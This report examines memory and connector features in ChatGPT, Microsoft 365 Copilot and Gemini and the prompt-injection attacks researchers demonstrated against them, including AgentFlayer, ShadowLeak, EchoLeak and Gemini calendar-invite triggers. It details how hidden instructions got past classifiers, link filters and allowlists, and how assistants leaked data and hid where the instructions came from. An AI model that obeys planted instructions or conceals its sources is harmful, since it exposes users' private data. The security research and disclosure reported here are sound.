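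These researchers demonstrated attacks but did not show how often criminals use them. Their reports show that lasting instructions were still possible 15 months after the SpAIware fix. The reports predate the memory system of June 2026, which may be safer or less safe. That system no longer depends on the model calling a tool in the middle of a chat, so an attacker cannot simply trigger that tool. But its background process reads whole conversations, and may treat hostile text that the model ignored at the time as a fact about the user. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger.

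### Computer History

Computer History, which OpenAI released on 13 August 2026, extends memory beyond ChatGPT. It records what the user does in other Mac apps and on websites so that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can continue a task without the user having to explain it. OpenAI said it does not record the screen, the microphone or private browsing. Users have to switch it on, and they can pause it, choose which apps it covers and delete entries. OpenAI did not offer it in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area at first, but added them for Pro users a week later.

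Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that the feature uses macOS's accessibility tools, which let software read on-screen text and track clicks, typing and app switches. Kaspersky compares it with Microsoft's Recall, which caused a public outcry by taking regular screenshots. Recording text and events avoids storing images, but the text can be just as private, and it can include messages from friends who have not agreed to be recorded.

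The Mac keeps the raw records for 48 hours, according to TweakTown. OpenAI's servers process them into summaries, which the app saves on the user's computer as unencrypted plain text until the user deletes them. Other programs running under the same Mac account, including malware, may be able to read these summaries of the user's work.

OpenAI published these risks itself. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes its warning that if a user visits a website containing malicious instructions, "ChatGPT or Codex might follow those instructions". OpenAI also advised people not to use the feature with communication apps. This is much more candid than anything it published with saved memories or dreaming. However, the warnings are in the documentation, not the release note. The advice on communication apps is also a lot to ask of users,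 who would have to exclude the programs where they do much of their work.

The warning also applies to older features, since a connected Gmail account exposes ChatGPT to hidden text. In its release note on using Gmail as context, OpenAI told people how to disconnect the app but did not mention hidden instructions.

### Flattery, advertising and health

Memory can also cause problems without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The update changed when the model saved memories and made it more proactive in guiding conversations. OpenAI withdrew it four days later because of "overly agreeable responses". Since the release combined several changes, its timing does not show whether memory was part of the cause.

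Memory could plausibly make a model more sycophantic. The summary that Willison extracted had a section on the kind of response he liked. If a user tends to reward praise, such a section could prompt the model for more of it at the start of every chat. The same section could also help a user who prefers blunt criticism. Willison's summary recorded that he often checked the model's answers and asked for other sources, which might make a model more careful. To measure the effect, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same model with and without a user's profile, and compare how often it agrees with mistaken claims. OpenAI's three memory tests do not measure this. They reward the model for following users' stated preferences.

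ChatGPT also uses memories in ways that people may not expect. Since April 2025 it has been able to use them to write search queries, which it sends to outside search companies, so a search for restaurants might include the user's diet or home town. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. If the user has personalised ads switched on, ChatGPT can choose ads partly on the basis of past chats and memories. OpenAI does not pass this information to advertisers. OpenAI may use remembered information from personal accounts to train its models unless the user has turned this off.

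The benefits and risks of memory are hard to separate when it stores health information. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. An assistant that avoided remembering health details would have missed it. In 2024 OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering such details unless asked. Its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, states that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

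The new memory system is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI tells administrators that patients' health information should not go into it, because the company's contract for handling such data does not cover the feature. Ordinary users can enter health information into the same kind of system without seeing that advice.

### Whether user controls are enough

OpenAI mainly responds to worries about memory by saying that users are in control. They can turn memory off, correct the summary, delete saved notes, or use a temporary chat, which by default neither uses nor creates memories. Parents can turn memory off for a teenager's linked account. Since May 2026, a "Sources" button under some answers has shown which chats, notes, files or emails ChatGPT used. In June, OpenAI added a command that deletes the memories in the summary and turns memory off.

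Some of these controls are better than what came before. In 2025 Willison needed a special prompt to see his summary, but users with the new system can open theirs from a menu. The Sources button would probably have shown him where the Half Moon Bay sign came from. The settings do most of what people need if they regret telling ChatGPT something or never wanted it to remember anything.

OpenAI acknowledges that the memory summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use, and that Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a topic but does not delete the underlying information. To remove one fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up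 to 30 days. If a user turns memory off but keeps their chats, ChatGPT can build new memories from those chats when the user turns it on again. Even with memory off, OpenAI makes limited use of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations.

The controls help least against planted memories, because they depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. In 2024 the "Memory updated" notice gave people a chance to notice, since it appeared in the same chat as the document that caused it. Rehberger advised users to look for it and to review their memories regularly. The new system works in the background and draws on many conversations, so a strange entry may turn up long after the user opened the file it came from. An attacker can also write a memory that looks ordinary, such as a wrong address for the company's expenses form, which a user reading the summary would have no reason to delete.

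People in Europe had to turn on references to past chats, so they decided about memory before ChatGPT summarised their old conversations. Elsewhere, OpenAI turned the feature on automatically for people who already used memory, although the European opt-in shows that it knew how to ask first. Many of these people had a profile before they knew the feature existed.

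## Email, file and calendar connectors in ChatGPT

Connectors give ChatGPT access to mailboxes, shared folders and calendars, which receive new content from other people every day. OpenAI first offered them in May 2025, in a research mode that users had to select. By October 2026, ChatGPT could search several mailboxes in one conversation, send email and text messages, and use medical records and bank data when they seemed relevant.

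OpenAI announced most of these steps in one short entry each. Some of the most important steps added no new service and only changed how freely ChatGPT could use already connected accounts. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes.

| Date | Change | Who got it, and the default or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | GitHub in deep research | Plus, Pro and Team users, at first outside Europe for Plus and Pro |
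| 4 June 2025 | Eleven services in deep research, including Gmail and Outlook | Paid plans; users select each connector for every report |
| 24 June 2025 | File services such as Google Drive and Dropbox in ordinary chat | Pro users outside Europe |
| 12 and 13 August 2025 | Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts in ordinary chat | Pro, then Plus; ChatGPT uses them automatically once connected |
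| 27 March 2026 | New write actions for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox | Existing users must reconnect the app |
| 8 April 2026 | Shared Outlook mailboxes and calendars | Depends on the user's Microsoft permissions |
| 15 May 2026 | Finances | Pro users in the US; cannot move money |
| 8 June 2026 | Writing and sending email inside a chat | Paid plans on the web; the user chooses to send |
| 18 June 2026 | Choice of when ChatGPT asks before using an app | Web, iOS and Android |
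| 23 July 2026 | Health, after a small test in January | Adults in the US on personal plans |
| 20 August 2026 | Apple Messages | Newer Macs; asks before sending by default |
| 28 August 2026 | Several Google accounts in one chat | Paid plans |
| 14 September 2026 | New Health connections follow the general app setting | "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it |
| 2 October 2026 | Finances | Free and Go users in the US |
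| 27 October 2026 | iCloud Mail and Calendar | All plans |

### From research reports to ordinary chat

In deep research, a user who wanted a report based on their email had to switch on the Gmail connector and select it again for each report. This was tedious, but it meant that ChatGPT read the mailbox only during a job the user had started for that purpose.

On 12 August 2025 OpenAI removed this step for ordinary chat. After a user connected Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Contacts, ChatGPT would "automatically reference them when relevant". Deep research, which was slower and used less often, kept the step and so had a stricter control than ordinary chat.

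The change is useful because someone who asks when their flight leaves can get the answer from the airline's email without first picking a data source. But the model can now open the mailbox without being told to, even during a conversation about something else. Each search may also bring in text from strangers, so hidden instructions could reach the model in more chats even if the user does nothing differently.

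OpenAI's entries for 12 and 13 August explain how to connect the accounts but do not discuss this risk. By then the company had received a private report of an attack on the Gmail connector, and other researchers had just publicly demonstrated one on Google Drive.

### The poisoned document

On 6 August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity presented an attack called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, according to OODA Loop's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak Secret Data Via ChatGPT*.

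Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which the attacker hid instructions in a document using tiny white text. The victim, who had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT, uploaded the document and asked for a summary. The model followed the instructions, searching the victim's Drive for API keys and adding them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the attacker, as in Rehberger's SpAIware attack.

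OpenAI's check on image addresses blocked Zenity's first attempt, so the researchers moved their image to Azure Blob Storage, a Microsoft hosting service that ChatGPT trusted. Anyone can rent space there and log every request for their files, including any data added to the address, so checking where an image comes from does little to stop attackers who use the same service.

Accounts of the attack differ on what the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with someone was enough. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, describes an attack with no user interaction. In Zenity's own account, the victim uploads the file, and "zero-click" means the victim does nothing more after that. A document that was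 only in a shared folder would first have to turn up in one of ChatGPT's searches, which could well happen but is a different attack from the one Zenity documented.

Bargury told Wired that he had reported the problem earlier in the year and that OpenAI had quickly added protections against his technique. Zenity warned that attackers could attack any other connected service the same way.

### The calendar invitation

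In September 2025 the software developer Eito Miyamura posted a video of an attack that needed only the victim's email address. The attacker sent a calendar invitation containing instructions, which the victim did not have to accept. When the victim later asked ChatGPT to check their calendar and help them prepare for the day, the model read the invitation, searched the victim's email and sent what it found to the attacker.

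Miyamura's demonstration used ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets people connect their own tools through MCP. OpenAI required users to approve actions in that mode, so the victim had to click through an approval request. Miyamura argued that people grow tired of these requests and accept them without reading them.

This makes the calendar attack the easiest of the three for a user to stop, since a careful person might notice a request to email a stranger. The standard Gmail connector was also less exposed at the time, because OpenAI did not announce sending email from a chat until June 2026. But calendar invitations are not a risk only in developer mode. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the report on the third attack, lists them among the routes into deep research.

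### ShadowLeak

In Radware's attack, the victim had connected Gmail to deep research, left web browsing on, and asked for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. The attacker controlled only one email, which contained hidden instructions for the agent to find the employee's name and address in another message and add them to a URL that looked like that of an official staff directory. The agent opened the URL, and the attacker's server recorded the details.

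The first versions of the attack failed. The agent recognised plain requests to send personal data elsewhere, and it sometimes searched for a suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers used the agent's visible reasoning to see where each attempt had gone wrong, and rewrote the email until the agent complied in every repeated test.

AgentFlayer depended on the victim's app loading an image, whereas ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's own servers. An employer monitoring its staff's computers and network would not have seen that request, and the victim saw only the report they had asked for.

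The attack also casts doubt on the ban on arbitrary web addresses described in the deep research system card of February 2025. Four months later, the agent in Radware's test opened an address with private data attached. Radware found restrictions that blocked some attempts but not others, and no limit on destinations comparable to the check on images. OpenAI may have loosened the rule when it added connectors, or the rule may have had gaps from the start. Either way, anyone relying on the card in June 2025 would have expected a protection that Radware could bypass.

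Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025, two weeks after Gmail reached deep research. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI neutralised the attack. The fix blocked that email, but Radware later got past ChatGPT's protections again in its ZombieAgent work.

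### From reading to sending

Until spring 2026, OpenAI's email announcements mainly covered finding and summarising messages. On 27 March, OpenAI added write actions to the apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox. On 8 April, it extended the Outlook apps to shared mailboxes, such as a sales team's. ChatGPT could read a shared mailbox, move its messages and send plain-text email on its behalf. It could also create, change, cancel and delete events in shared calendars.

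The change in the April entry is more significant than the small improvement for office workers it appears to be, because strangers regularly write to shared mailboxes and messages sent from one carry the organisation's name. OpenAI told users to give ChatGPT the exact address of the mailbox they wanted, which makes it less likely to pick the wrong one. The entry does not cover what might happen if an incoming message contains instructions.

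On 8 June OpenAI announced that users could write and send email through Gmail or Outlook without leaving the chat. ChatGPT prepares a draft, and the user decides whether to send it. This is a sensible design, since the user can read the text and the recipient's address before sending.

A connector for Apple Messages followed on 20 August, for Macs with Apple's own chips. It lets ChatGPT search the user's text messages and send new ones, and by default ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients. Anyone who knows a phone number can text it, so ChatGPT may also read messages from strangers. Many banks and websites send login codes by text, which makes a message history valuable to a thief.

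Eight days later, users could connect several Google accounts at once. Notebookcheck (2026) found this useful for comparing calendars but noted that OpenAI requests permission to do much more than read Gmail and Google Calendar. Because a person's work and private mailboxes can now be open in the same conversation, an instruction hidden in an email to one account might lead the model to search the other. On 17 September OpenAI extended support for multiple accounts to other plugins and to all plans.

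iCloud Mail and Calendar became available in ChatGPT on 27 October on every plan, including the free one. ChatGPT can search iCloud email and change calendar events.

### The permission settings of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI let users choose whether ChatGPT always asks before using a connected app, asks before making any change, or asks only before important changes. OpenAI announced these options in one bullet point, in a list that also covered pronunciation help and easier ways to pin chats. The announcement came twelve weeks after the first of that spring's write actions.

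The settings protect people best against unwanted changes. With the middle option, ChatGPT can search someone's calendar freely but has to ask before it deletes a meeting. This option would probably have interrupted the calendar attack as well, because sending an email counts as a change.

The middle option would have done little against AgentFlayer or ShadowLeak. In both attacks, ChatGPT read private data and then requested a web address, without changing anything in Google Drive or Gmail. The two looser settings let ChatGPT read data without asking the user.

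"Always ask" might have exposed AgentFlayer, because a person who had asked for a summary of an uploaded file would have seen a request to search their Drive, which should have looked odd. It would not have helped much with ShadowLeak, because the victim had told the agent to read their email and would have expected a request to do so.

The third option depends on how ChatGPT decides that a change is important, which the June entry does not explain. ChatGPT may rely partly on the labels that developers attach to their tools. By September the default for people who had not changed their settings was "Allow low-risk actions", which seems closest to the third option. Most users therefore probably have one of the looser settings without having chosen it.

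Strict settings also carry a risk. If ChatGPT asks about every search, people may start to approve everything, as Miyamura warned, including the one request that matters. If it asked by default only before sending, deleting or paying, people might give each request more attention. That is a fair argument for asking less often about changes, but it does not make it safe for ChatGPT to read text from strangers.

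### Health and Finances

OpenAI introduced Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT. A small group of early users could connect medical records, Apple Health and wellness apps. OpenAI said Health conversations, memory and files were "kept separate from the rest of ChatGPT" and that it did not use them to train its foundation models.

In the version that reached US adults on 23 July, people could still open a Health tab, but they could also ask about their records in an ordinary chat. OpenAI kept the promise on training and added that it would not use connected records to target advertisements. The July entry has no promise of separation, but OpenAI wrote that users controlled what they connected and when ChatGPT could use it.

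On 14 September OpenAI changed that second control for new connections, which now follow the user's general setting for plugins. The default, "Allow low-risk actions", lets ChatGPT use connected health data whenever it seems relevant, without asking each time. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as, in OpenAI's example, emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. Users can change the setting for Health separately.

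| | January 2026 | After 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT uses the data | A dedicated space, separate from other chats | The Health tab and ordinary chats |
| Asking before use | Not described in the entry | Not for ordinary use, by default |
| Training of foundation models | Not used | Not used, according to the July entry |

OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. This is better evidence than companies usually give for a default, and it suggests that most people found the requests a nuisance. But up to 30% had not made that choice. New users who want to be asked must now find the setting themselves, and people who never open the settings will not know they had a choice.

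Early users in January were also deciding about a different product, one that kept medical records in a closed space where they would rarely appear alongside text from strangers. In an ordinary chat, the same records can appear alongside a web page, a shared document or another company's plugin. If one of these contains a hidden instruction that leads the model to look up a diagnosis, "Allow low-risk actions" may treat the lookup as routine. OpenAI says Health has layered privacy and security safeguards, which may well reduce this risk, but in its September entry it discusses the new default only as a matter of convenience.

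Finances also opened in stages, starting on 15 May 2026 with Pro users in the US, who connected their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Plus users got it on 26 June and Free and Go users on 2 October. In September OpenAI added credit reports from Experian for some paying users, through a separate connection.

OpenAI stated in the launch entry for Finances that ChatGPT cannot move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. This is useful safety information. These limits prevent the worst thing a hidden instruction could do with a bank account, but they do not rule out a leak of balances and spending, which a fraudster could use to choose targets and write convincing messages that mention their shops or subscriptions.

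### Connector scores in the system cards

OpenAI tests its models against attacks on connectors, so the claim that connectors came without safety documentation is only partly right. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, compares seven models. In the connector test, OpenAI places hostile instructions in the text that a tool returns and measures whether they override the model's real instructions. The best score is 1. A second test uses stronger attacks and covers web search and function-calling, in which the model uses developer-defined tools.

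| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about a third of the connector attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 Thinking and almost none against the newest models. Most of the improvement came between the releases of GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

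They also show how exposed early users were. Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts had been available in ordinary chat for three months when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The table has no score for GPT-5, the model OpenAI used when it launched the automatic Gmail feature. The closest earlier figures are the data-theft results in the ChatGPT agent card, published 26 days before that launch, but they are for a different product that used a visual browser.

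A perfect connector score covers only attacks that OpenAI describes as known, so a model may do well partly because OpenAI has already trained it to resist them. The ShadowLeak researchers kept rewriting their email until it worked, and a test of known attacks cannot reproduce this.

On 3 August 2026 OpenAI added a harder test to the card, using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in one set of tests, compared with 13% for human testers. Sol's 3.77% failure rate on instructions hidden in material from tools comes from tests with GPT-Red. TechRepublic reported failure rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

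The model with a perfect score on known connector attacks still failed about one time in 27 against GPT-Red, a skilled and inventive attacker. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, since the GPT-Red scenarios are not limited to connectors. But the GPT-Red result is a better guide to what a determined criminal with similar tools might manage. GPT-Red controlled only one message in each attempt, while someone attacking a real mailbox can send several emails that support each other.

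Neither test covers the choices users make. OpenAI does not separate the connector results by service, so readers cannot compare Gmail with Google Drive. It also does not report how often private data left the system or what happens under each permission setting. The closest results are for computer use, in which the model operates a computer by itself. OpenAI tested whether the model asks for confirmation when it should, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Those results may not apply to connected apps, where the software could enforce the permission setting regardless of what the model does.

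The scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary chat on 6 August and left the July versions in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks. After four weeks, the July table no longer covered the models in ordinary chat. In September, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, and again in its safety overview, that Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people chatting with ChatGPT do not use Astra. Since October, the default has been GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users, and OpenAI covers these models in separate documents.

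### What users could read before connecting an account

One connector release had a relevant system card ready in time. On 5 May 2026, ChatGPT began using connected Gmail accounts as background for its answers, and GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated the day before, has a section on prompt injection. Users could have read it before connecting a mailbox, but the release notes for the two changes do not mention the card.

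Most of the other steps followed the June 2025 pattern, in which OpenAI published system cards for new models but only release notes for wider access. No new model accompanied the permission to send from a shared mailbox or the September default for Health. In each case, the most recent card described how well the model resisted hostile text and the release note described what the model could now access, but nobody had combined the two for users.

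The connector test measures how likely an attack is to succeed, but gives little indication of the damage when one does. On likelihood alone, OpenAI could reasonably argue that if a model resists every attack in the test, adding a second mailbox should not change the result, so a new report for each service would repeat the old one. But between 2025 and 2026, the damage from a single hidden instruction grew from a leaked document to a message sent in a company's name or a leaked medical history. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that cuts off much of ChatGPT's access to the web, suggests that OpenAI does not consider the model's resistance enough for everyone.

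## Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot: assistants built into email and office software

A ChatGPT user has to connect a mailbox before the assistant can read it. Google and Microsoft already store their customers' email, calendars and files, so they can give their assistants access through a licence or a product update. Microsoft 365 Copilot can use any work data that the user is allowed to open. Google's Gemini works with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and its phone app can also control lights and heating through Google Home.

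When a company buys Copilot, an administrator makes the decision, so employees may never have an occasion to look for a warning, as they would when connecting Gmail to ChatGPT themselves.

### Access by product update

Even administrators sometimes have little to decide when Copilot changes. In a 2026 notice about a redesigned Copilot app, Microsoft told administrators that they did not need to do anything to enable it. The same notice stated that the update changed how Copilot processes or accesses data. According to another notice, reproduced by itelio, two settings would stop blocking Copilot Chat in the mobile app, and the change was on by default. Administrators who had relied on those settings needed another way to keep Copilot off their staff's phones.

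*Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot*, an article on the website Office 365 IT Pros, reports that the new version of Outlook offers Copilot briefings each morning and evening, which neither users nor administrators can switch off. The site also tested a policy meant to keep email from outside the organisation away from Copilot. The policy did not work in that one test, and the site did not explain why.

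Microsoft can also reduce access to Copilot through an update. kurtsh (2026) reported in *Copilot Chat behavior changes for Microsoft 365 users coming April 15, 2026* that customers with more than 2,000 users would lose the basic version of Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. They would keep it in Outlook, where it can use email and calendars.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot by sending someone an email. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, worked when the recipient asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The recipient did not have to click on anything.

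*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three defences. The first was a classifier, a program that scans incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human reader, and they said it never mentioned AI or Copilot (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the employee later asked about a sensitive subject, Copilot added the email to the model's prompt along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive details into a web address.

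Microsoft's second defence removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It caught links written in the usual way but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The researchers used this variant for an image, which the user's app would load without a click.

The third defence was a list of approved sites from which the app could load images. Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one of its services would fetch any web address it received. The researchers sent their request through that service, and the private data reached their server. The email also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the user could not tell where the strange answer came from. AgentFlayer, the attack on ChatGPT's Google Drive connector, similarly exploited a trusted Microsoft hosting service.

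Microsoft gave the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made the attack public. Microsoft knew of no case of the attack being used against a customer.

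Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. The product was real, but the only known attackers were the researchers. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The victim had to click the link, which EchoLeak did not require. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

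Researchers found other attacks after the fix. *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (BeyondMachines, October 2025) reports that the researcher Adam Logue found a way to steal recent company emails using Copilot's support for Mermaid, a tool that turns text into diagrams. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports the security company Permiso's finding that text in an email could change Copilot's summary of it. An attacker could use this to put a phishing message in the summary, which the reader trusts more than an email from a stranger.

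### What Microsoft told customers about prompt injection

In September 2024, before EchoLeak, Microsoft released a standing risk document for Copilot called a Transparency Note. *Now available* (Summers, 2024) announced it as a central account of how Copilot works, what it cannot do well and how Microsoft tests it. The announcement mentions red-team testing and human oversight but not prompt injection, although Microsoft had fixed the invisible-link attack two months earlier.

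In July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published a post on its defences against indirect prompt injection. Some are probabilistic, such as classifiers, which catch attacks most of the time. Others are deterministic and block a known way of sending data out whatever the model does. EchoLeak illustrates why Microsoft needs both. The email's wording got it past the classifier, and the attack got past the other two defences through gaps that ordinary programming could close.

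Microsoft's security page for Copilot lists three defences against prompt injection. Classifiers look for attacks, a person has to start or approve sensitive actions such as sending an email, and Microsoft removes unnecessary ways for data to leave. The page does not mention EchoLeak, which recently got past the classifiers and used a route that the third defence should have closed.

Microsoft also argues on the page that an attacker can reach only what the user could already open. This limits the damage, especially if the victim is a junior employee, but less so if the victim is a finance director or works at a company where many people can open folders they don't need.

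In February 2026 Microsoft retired the Transparency Note and moved its information to a new page, the application card. The card lists "indirect jailbreak", apparently Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, among the risks Microsoft tested. It does not give the number of attacks tried or how many succeeded. Its limitations section covers bias, unsupported languages and the need for an internet connection, but not hidden instructions in email. If Microsoft moved the old text with few changes, the Transparency Note probably had the same gap.

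Microsoft gives a clearer warning in the card about agents that operate a browser or desktop. It acknowledges that these agents can increase security and privacy risks, and advises administrators to restrict which sites they can visit.

Customers also have to assess some of the risks themselves. In June 2025 Microsoft gave public-sector customers a template, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA*, for writing a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. A customer can describe its own data far better than Microsoft can, but it cannot test Copilot's defences as thoroughly, so its assessment of attacks depends on what Microsoft discloses.

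### Copilot Cowork

At the time of EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers needed a web address to get the data out. Microsoft changed this with Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across Microsoft's apps. According to Microsoft's 30 March notice, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), Cowork would act with user approval. Organisations had to enrol in the Frontier preview programme, and those in the EU had to enable Cowork explicitly. Customers therefore had more choice than they did under the notices about Outlook and the mobile app.

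In May, the security company PromptArmor described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how hidden instructions could make Cowork leak files, because Cowork automatically approved sending emails and Teams messages. The attack often worked even with strong models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft's security page had presented human approval for sending email as a main defence against prompt injection, so customers had reason to think they were protected.

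PromptArmor reported a second flaw to Microsoft on 24 June. In its example, a user asks Cowork to compare a contract with a proposal. A malicious skill added to the agent then runs commands that can leak Outlook emails, SharePoint files and earlier chats. Pressing the stop button did not help. PromptArmor lists the flaw as mitigated as of 19 August.

Microsoft also offers Cowork to individuals. In the August version of its Transparency Note for them, Microsoft (2026) warned that agents may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and advised users to check results closely. The limitations section of the business card lacks this warning. Microsoft also promised that users would approve sensitive actions. The warning comes last in a list of limitations that begins with stereotyping, and Microsoft gives no test results for it. In the November version, Microsoft (2026) added guidance for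 teenagers and their parents but left the warning almost unchanged.

These were demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft reports that some businesses already try to plant instructions in assistants for profit. They publish links that open an assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt tries to make the assistant remember the company as a source to recommend; it doesn't steal email. Microsoft observed such attempts across several assistants, with varying success.

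### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 scenarios in which a hostile email or calendar invitation targets users of Gemini's web and phone apps or Google Assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address. In most of the demonstrations, the attacker's instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation.

In one case, the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. Gemini has separate agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home, and a central model selects which to use. Google had designed the system so that the calendar agent could not start the home agent directly. But the calendar agent included the invitation's title in its answer to the central model. The title contained an instruction to open the windows once the user typed "thanks" or something similar. The victim thanked Gemini, and the windows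 opened.

The delay mattered because the harmful action came in response to a later message that seemed unrelated to the invitation. The researchers used the same method to turn on a boiler, start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video, and open a web address containing the titles of six meetings. Rehberger had used a similar delay to plant false memories in Gemini.

All the tests used the researchers' own accounts. The paper's total is 14 scenarios, but it describes its own demonstrations for 11 of them. For disinformation, the researchers relied on Rehberger's earlier work, and they argued from their other results that phishing and a self-spreading email worm were possible.

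The researchers rated each scenario by combining its likely damage with how easy it would be to carry out, then rated it again assuming the assistant had a set of defences they recommended.

| Scenarios | Risk before | Risk with recommended defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
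| Offensive messages, turning on a boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios were initially rated high or worse (71%, although the paper gives 73%). The lower ratings in the last column are estimates of how hard an attack would be against the recommended defences, not results from testing Google's fixes. The recommended defences included checking an agent's output for suspicious commands and limiting how many agents could run in one step.

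The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Nassi and colleagues averaged scores from 0 to 3 for six factors, such as the attacker's skill and equipment. With the defences in place the average is 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely". They assumed an attacker would need several months to prepare. If a few weeks were enough, the average would rise to 1.33, and all six risks now rated medium would become high.

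The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare defences. Google then required confirmation for more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers for hidden instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and said the defences held, but gave no figures. Google's response, printed in the paper, called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a working product. There is no sign that anyone used them against the public.

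### Google's tests of Gemini's resistance

Google had published its own research on the problem in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes testing in much more detail than Microsoft's notes do.

Each test simulated a conversation in which the user had revealed something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of their last email, which contained hidden instructions. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called the email tool and sent the correct number to the attacker. In a second version, the instructions were in a shared calendar event, and Gemini had to write the number into the event's description.

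Google used automated attackers that kept improving their instructions. The most effective method, a tree search, generated variations and kept those that brought the model closest to the action the attacker wanted. An "actor-critic" method had one model suggest instructions while another criticised them. Beam search added random pieces of text to a plain request and kept any that made success more likely. Google tested the resulting instructions on conversations that the attackers had not seen while developing them.

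Without special defences, Gemini 2.0 Flash was easy to fool, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and the correct response. The table shows the success rate of the best attack each method found.

| Test and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
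| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
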